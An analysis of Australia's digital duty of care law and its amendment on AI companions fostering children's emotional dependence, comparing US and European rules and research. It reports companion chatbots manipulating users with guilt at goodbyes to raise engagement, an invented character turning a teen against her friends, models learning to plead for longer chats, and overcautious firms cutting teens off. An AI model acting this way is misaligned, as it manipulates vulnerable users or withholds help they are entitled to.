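The age-restricted codes restrict kinds of material and have no rule on attachment, so a companion chatbot can comply with all of them and still become a lonely 13-year-old's only confidant. Parliament addressed this gap on 25 November 2026 by passing the digital duty of care, which requires companies to reduce foreseeable harm from their services. An amendment on chatbots adds emotional dependence to the harms the law covers.

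### Harm that builds up through a relationship

Fraser and colleagues point out that people talk to companions privately and over long periods, so the harm rarely comes from a single message. A chatbot could agree two hundred times with a teenager who says that nobody likes her, without once producing anything that a filter would block. Fraser and colleagues sort the rules on companion chatbots into three kinds:

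- "Locks and blocks" keep children out or stop the chatbot from producing certain material.
- Relational measures address the relationship itself, for example by reminding users that the character is not human or steering them back towards other people.
- Accountability measures make a company assess its risks, report to a regulator and answer for failures.

They consider the Australian code for standalone services strong on access restrictions, blocking and accountability but weak on relationships. By contrast, OpenAI's voluntary rules for ChatGPT tell the model to respond to signs of emotional reliance and respect the user's real-world relationships, but nobody outside the company can enforce them.

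Fraser and colleagues argue that even a law combining the best of both would be too narrow. A company that controls someone's closest confidant has power over that person and earns money from the attachment, and a list of known harms does not address that power. They therefore recommend a general, open-ended duty of care.

They analysed laws and policies and did not measure harm themselves, so their case is stronger on how harm could happen than on how often it does. They acknowledge that the frequency of true dependence is unsettled, and that the word "dependence" is controversial because people don't usually describe reliance on a friend that way. They also report that companions often complement human relationships rather than replace them.

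Weakening a user's attachment to a chatbot can also hurt the user. When OpenAI reduced the simulated emotion in ChatGPT, users protested and some described a sense of loss. Users reacted similarly when Replika tried to deal with overdependence. Fraser and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could change its tone or pace before refusing to talk.

### New York and California

New York and California wrote their 2025 laws around companionship, whereas the Australian codes depend on what a chatbot can generate.

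| | New York, 2025 | California, 2025 | Australia's code for standalone services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a chatbot in | Companionship | Companionship | Ability to generate restricted material |
| General assistants such as ChatGPT | Unclear | Apparently covered | Covered, unless the risk is immaterial |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every three hours | For children, and for adults who could reasonably be misled | None |
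| When a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | No specific response |
| Sexual material and minors | No rule | Reasonable measures against explicit material | Age checks or filters, depending on the risk |

New York and California treat ChatGPT differently because their exclusions are worded differently. New York excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California excludes those "used only for" such purposes. California also lets people who suffer harm sue for damages.

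A notice every three hours is a weak remedy for dependence, because most users already know that they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Still, reminders are easy to add, and Fraser and colleagues think they may help some users.

New York has since gone much further. On 28 October 2026, its governor signed a second law that restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18 (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The restricted features include simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided earlier. Every user gets the children's version until the company establishes that they are an adult.

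An official can check a list like this quickly. For example, she can tell the chatbot about a quarrel with a friend on Monday and see whether it brings up the quarrel on Tuesday. But the same test could also flag a chatbot that harmlessly asks whether the two have made up.

The European Commission has instead proposed a rule based on likely effects. Its KIDS Act would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). China brought in rules against emotional dependence in July (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*). Australia's new rule is closer to the European proposal than to New York's list.

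### Who owes the duty of care

The government bases its case for a new duty of care on a review of the Online Safety Act. The review concluded that the existing framework had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The law as passed covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, and gives providers specific obligations to users under 18, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

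The detailed definitions below come from the Australian Government's September draft. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so individual clauses may differ in the Act.

Under the draft, the duty falls on whoever provides an online service and on anyone "in a position to exercise day-to-day control" of it. A companion app like Wren is covered as a designated internet service. The company that licenses a model to Wren would probably not be covered unless it also helped run the app.

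The communications minister can exempt services that pose little risk to Australians, as well as services that Australians use "minimally", whatever the risk. The second exemption could in theory cover a dangerous companion app with a few hundred Australian users. The minister, Anika Wells, has used cafés and bookkeepers to illustrate the exclusions, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026).

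Each responsible company must ensure a "safe online environment", so far as is reasonably practicable. In such an environment:

- everyone in Australia is protected from seriously harmful material and conduct, such as encouragement of suicide or self-harm
- children are also protected from pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, bullying and anything else that could seriously harm a child
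- children are protected from harms linked to a service's design features.

The duty of care matters for AI companions because it also protects adults. A Tier 1 provider can meet its main duty under the codes with an age check, but the duty of care requires it to deal with what its chatbot tells a suicidal 19-year-old.

The draft's design provisions suit social networks better than AI companions. They list features such as personalised recommendations, endless feeds, visible likes and disappearing posts, but not simulated affection, memory or unprompted messages. The list is not exhaustive, so eSafety could argue that these count too. Without the amendment on chatbots, though, a case about emotional dependence would have had to rely on that argument or on proof that the chatbot could seriously harm a child.

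### What a company must do

"Reasonably practicable" is a test from Australian workplace safety law. A company must weigh how likely and how serious the harm is, what it knows or ought to know about the risk, and what it could do to reduce it. It considers cost and privacy last, including whether either is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk.

Suppose that when users say goodnight, Wren's characters beg them to stay. Wren could stop this by rewriting the characters' instructions and testing the result, which might take an engineer a week. It would be hard to call that effort grossly disproportionate to a risk to thousands of teenagers. It would be easier to say the same of having staff read every teenager's conversations for signs of dependence, which would be expensive and intrusive.

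The draft refers to the cost "associated with" ways of reducing a risk, but it is unclear whether that includes the revenue Wren loses when teenagers log off sooner. If all of that lost revenue counted, the companies that profit most from children's attachment would have the best excuse for doing nothing. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, but no court has considered it.

Every provider must assess its risks at least once a year, and before any change that could introduce new ones. The assessment must identify the design features behind each risk and the people it affects. The provider must also record how well it expects its safeguards to work and why. eSafety can require the provider to hand over the assessment within 30 days.

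These requirements go further than the code's. Under the code, a provider must reassess its risk only before a change that would move it into a higher tier. Under the draft, an update that made Wren's characters more possessive would require a new assessment, even if the characters produced no more restricted material. eSafety could also set the benchmarks that companies use in their assessments. For example, it could make companion companies measure how often their characters discourage a child from leaving.

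The draft also replaces transparency notices tied to the Basic Online Safety Expectations with broader reports on safety. eSafety could ask about emerging harms or performance against a benchmark, so it could more easily justify a question about dependence. At the current value of a penalty unit, the maximum penalty for a company that ignored a demand for a report would be A$10.92 million, about 13 times the A$825,000 that eSafety cited when it wrote to the four companion companies.

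### Penalties and the right to sue

Under the draft, a court can penalise a company for breaching the duty itself, whereas under the codes it can penalise a company only for disobeying a direction. The draft sets the maximum penalty at 60,000 penalty units, which the law firm Lander & Rogers puts at A$21.84 million. The maximum for a company is five times that, or A$109.2 million.

The government lacked a Senate majority, so it made a deal with the Greens, a minor party, the day before the vote. The deal raised the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Information Age gives the maximum as A$109 million or up to 5%, presumably whichever is greater.

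The percentage exceeds A$109.2 million only for a company with global revenue above about A$2.2 billion. It therefore affects the largest technology companies, including those that make the general assistants that many more children use for companionship, but not small companion companies, for which A$109.2 million is already ruinous.

The deal also gave people a right to sue companies for damages, which *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) treats as central to the law. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted by So, says the original framework had no dedicated right to compensation. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) says people could have a clearer path to sue over "recognised psychological harm" from addictive features or harmful content.

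If a court reads that phrase as requiring a diagnosable condition, a teenager's distress at losing a character would not be enough on its own. Her family would presumably also have to show that the company breached its duty and that the breach caused the harm. Causation would be the hardest part to prove if she was already depressed when she started using the app. But the family may have evidence that eSafety usually lacks, because the whole conversation may still be on her phone.

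A private claim may also be more likely than a government penalty to recover money from a company with no Australian assets, because foreign courts are often more willing to enforce a judgment that compensates an injured person than to collect another government's penalties. However, few families could afford to enforce a judgment abroad.

### When the codes end

AI companion companies do not have to comply with the duty yet. Under the draft bill, it begins 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law. If the Act keeps that timetable, the duty will begin in late 2027 or soon afterwards.

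The age-restricted codes and the rules on unlawful material remain in force until the duty begins, when the draft repeals them. The law firm Mallesons notes in *Digital duty of care* (2026) that the Expectations also end. The first compliance reports under the code for standalone services can fall due from March 2027, which would leave eSafety several months to act on them before the duty begins.

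Under the general Australian rule, a company remains liable for breaches it committed before a law was repealed, so it could still be penalised for having disobeyed a direction. But breaking a code is not punishable in itself, so a company that ignored the code in the code's last weeks and received no direction would probably escape a penalty.

Repeal also removes much useful detail. The code explicitly requires age checks in Tier 1, so an official can find a breach by opening the app. The draft's mandatory steps are managing design features, assessing risks and taking effective measures, and they do not include age checks. eSafety would therefore have to show that a check was reasonably practicable, which should be easy for an erotic companion that had to have one the year before.

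The duty could be harder to apply to filters. eSafety can publish guidelines on the duty, but a company that departs from them does not automatically break the law. Much will depend on whether eSafety puts the code's requirements for testing and adjusting models in those guidelines or in its binding rules on risk assessments.

### The amendment on chatbots

The independent MP Kate Chaney had campaigned on the issue for months. Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia’s under-16 social media ban* (2026) cites Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, who warns that companions tend to agree with users and encourage them as conversations become "more and more delusional". In late October the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament.

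The House of Representatives passed the bill with Chaney's amendment on 28 October. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relies on a Guardian report, quotes the wording. The amendment covers anything a chatbot produces or does that both simulates emotional intimacy and "encourages or fosters" a child's dependence on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". News reports of the Senate's changes describe higher penalties and the right to sue but no change to this clause, so the House's wording has probably become law.

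Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that the amendment extends the definition of harmful material and conduct and does not prohibit children from using chatbots. Headlines that called it a ban on emotional intimacy overstated it, because the clause does not cover a chatbot that simulates intimacy without encouraging dependence. If the clause sits in the draft's list of things harmful to children, a company need only take reasonably practicable steps to protect them.

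The difference between "encourages" and "fosters" could decide many cases. A chatbot can encourage dependence even if the child ignores the encouragement, while "fosters" suggests that some dependence develops. Since either is enough, eSafety could build a case from the chatbot's messages without proving that a particular child became dependent.

The quoted wording does not require the company to have intended any of this. The clause would apply even if a model learned to plead because users rewarded it with longer conversations. The company could then dispute what it ought to have known.

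The phrase "in place of human relationships" narrows the rule considerably. Heavy use alone would not satisfy the clause, because a teenager may talk to a companion every evening and still see her friends every afternoon. Heavy use might, however, be a reason to look more closely.

### Three invented chatbots

Tally is a homework helper that teaches fractions to a 12-year-old boy. It greets him by name, praises his effort and tells him it enjoyed yesterday's session. He uses it every night and struggles without it. Tally should be outside the clause because its warmth is ordinary politeness for a tutor, and he depends on it for mathematics rather than for affection or company. That would change if it began telling him he could share secrets with it that his parents would not understand.

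A 14-year-old on Wren tells her AI character, Jamie, that she is going to meet some friends. Jamie replies that it will be miserable without her and that her friends never listen to her the way it does. This is close to a textbook case of encouraging emotional dependence, because Jamie simulates intimacy, tries to keep her in the chat and sets itself against her friends.

If she had said only that she was going to bed, the case would be less clear. Jamie's plea would still be manipulative, but it would interfere with her sleep rather than with a human relationship. eSafety would need to show that such pleas, repeated over weeks, encouraged her to rely on Jamie instead of other people. A company that wanted to be safe would remove them all, since a companion can be good without making a child feel guilty about sleeping.

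Harbour, a counselling bot, supports a 16-year-old with anxiety. It remembers what she has said, responds tenderly and is available at 3 a.m. She talks to it daily for three months, and it helps her write a message to her mother and practise what to say to the school counsellor. She depends on Harbour to some extent, and its tenderness could well count as simulated intimacy. But it directs her towards other people, so it does not encourage her to depend on it instead of them.

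But suppose the school counsellor has a four-month waiting list and her mother does not reply. Harbour is her main support because nobody else is available. The clause does not make clear whether a chatbot acts "in place of" a relationship that a child does not have. On a sensible reading, Harbour is lawful as long as it keeps trying to find her human help. A cautious company might make Harbour colder or exclude under-18s, leaving her with nobody to talk to at 3 a.m.

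### Studies of emotional reliance

The best evidence on pleading comes from De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In their experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by provoking curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

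The study is highly relevant to a case like Jamie's, but the participants in its experiments were adults, and extra messages after a goodbye are not the same as dependence. One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, used no such tactics, which is evidence that a company can reasonably avoid them.

Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied emotional dependence more directly. They randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation for four weeks. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who were already lonely may have chatted more.

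In the randomized part of the experiment, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, compared with open-ended chat. If that holds for teenagers, a company could not prevent dependence just by keeping its chatbot away from personal subjects.

There is less evidence on adolescents. Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and classed 17% as dependent on AI in the first survey and 24% in the second. Earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence, but earlier dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This is consistent with the idea that struggling children turn to chatbots, and it would help a company dispute causation in a damages claim. But the questions were about AI in general, and a companion designed to hold a child's attention could have a different effect.

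Common Sense Media (2025), an American children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers, using a broad definition of companions. About a third of those who had used one found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, but 80% spent more time with real friends than with companions. The Australian clause applies only when a chatbot replaces human relationships, which therefore seems to be much less common than enjoying the chatbot.

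### Can eSafety measure dependence well enough?

Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. A short test cannot detect such harm, so a researcher has to follow the same children for months, ask about their friendships as well as the chatbot, and compare them with similar children who used a different version.

There is also no settled way to measure emotional dependence. Fang and colleagues used a questionnaire adapted from research on dependence between people, and no cut-off score has legal standing in Australia. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million users. A different definition could produce a very different number. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed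 with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Detecting small effects would require large studies. If a design feature raised children's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,570 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Deliberately exposing children to a pleading chatbot would be unethical, but a company whose chatbot already pleads could remove the pleas from half of its teenage accounts first and compare the groups. The draft would let the minister make rules requiring companies to give approved university researchers access to such data.

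Measuring the chatbot's conduct is much easier. An official could set up accounts as a teenager, say goodbye in 100 varied conversations and count the replies that use guilt or disparage the user's friends. If 40 did, the true rate would probably be between 30% and 50%, provided the conversations were reasonably independent and typical. Manipulative goodbyes seem to be common enough on many apps for a small test to find them, unlike instructions for suicide, which testers struggle to rule out because they may appear in only one conversation in thousands.

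eSafety could therefore enforce the rule now against a character that plainly encourages a child to choose it over other people. It could not yet reliably enforce the rule against an affectionate chatbot that never does so but on which some children come to depend. For those cases, repeated risk assessments and access to company data are more promising than a penalty.

### Objections and replies

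Critics of the duty mainly object that it is vague. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, objects to "undefined concepts of harm", Information Age reports. The US ambassador, David Brat, complained of "vaguely defined" harms, according to ABC News. The examples of Jamie and Harbour show that the chatbot clause clearly covers some cases but leaves others uncertain. Workplace safety law has used the term "reasonably practicable" for decades, but employers can rely on long experience of what injures people. Companies that make AI companions have no comparable record, so eSafety's guidelines will matter more.

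Brat also predicted that large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. Mallesons likewise raised a possible chilling effect on expression. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill a "blank check for political censorship". Albanese responds that the law protects children by making technology companies responsible for safety.

The political objection is strongest against a part of the draft that has little to do with companions. It lists encouraging "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children, which could cover opinions as well as abuse. Parliament amended that definition, according to So, and Wells said the law was not about "disagreeing with feminism". A chatbot that begs a child not to see her friends is much further from political debate, and a company can change that behaviour without removing anyone's opinion.

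Overcaution is a more serious risk for chatbots, because a company may face a penalty for a character that is too affectionate but not for one that is too cold. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for an American technology think tank, warns that bans and content restrictions can cut children off from beneficial tools. It favours transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. A narrow rule against pleading would be such a safeguard. But a company that responded to it by excluding all teenagers, which the law does not require, would still cut them off from those tools.

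The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued that the Australian Government's draft gave the communications minister too much control over what Australians could see. Under the draft, the minister can add to the material that companies must protect children from if she is satisfied that it "may cause harm", a low threshold. She must ask for eSafety's advice but need not follow it. Parliament can normally disallow rules of this kind, but only after the minister has made them. The public had just two weeks, from 8 to 22 September, to comment on the draft.

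Brat also complained that the law would burden American companies more than their competitors. The duty applies to any service covered by the Act, wherever its owner is based, but penalties tied to global revenue fall hardest on the largest companies. Most of those are American, so the effect he describes is partly real.

The opposition may be able to repeal the law soon after the duty begins. Angus Taylor has promised to do so if his party wins the 2028 election. By then the codes will probably be gone, and repealing the duty would not automatically bring them back. If his government wanted specific limits on what AI companions can produce for children, it would have to restore the codes or write new rules.
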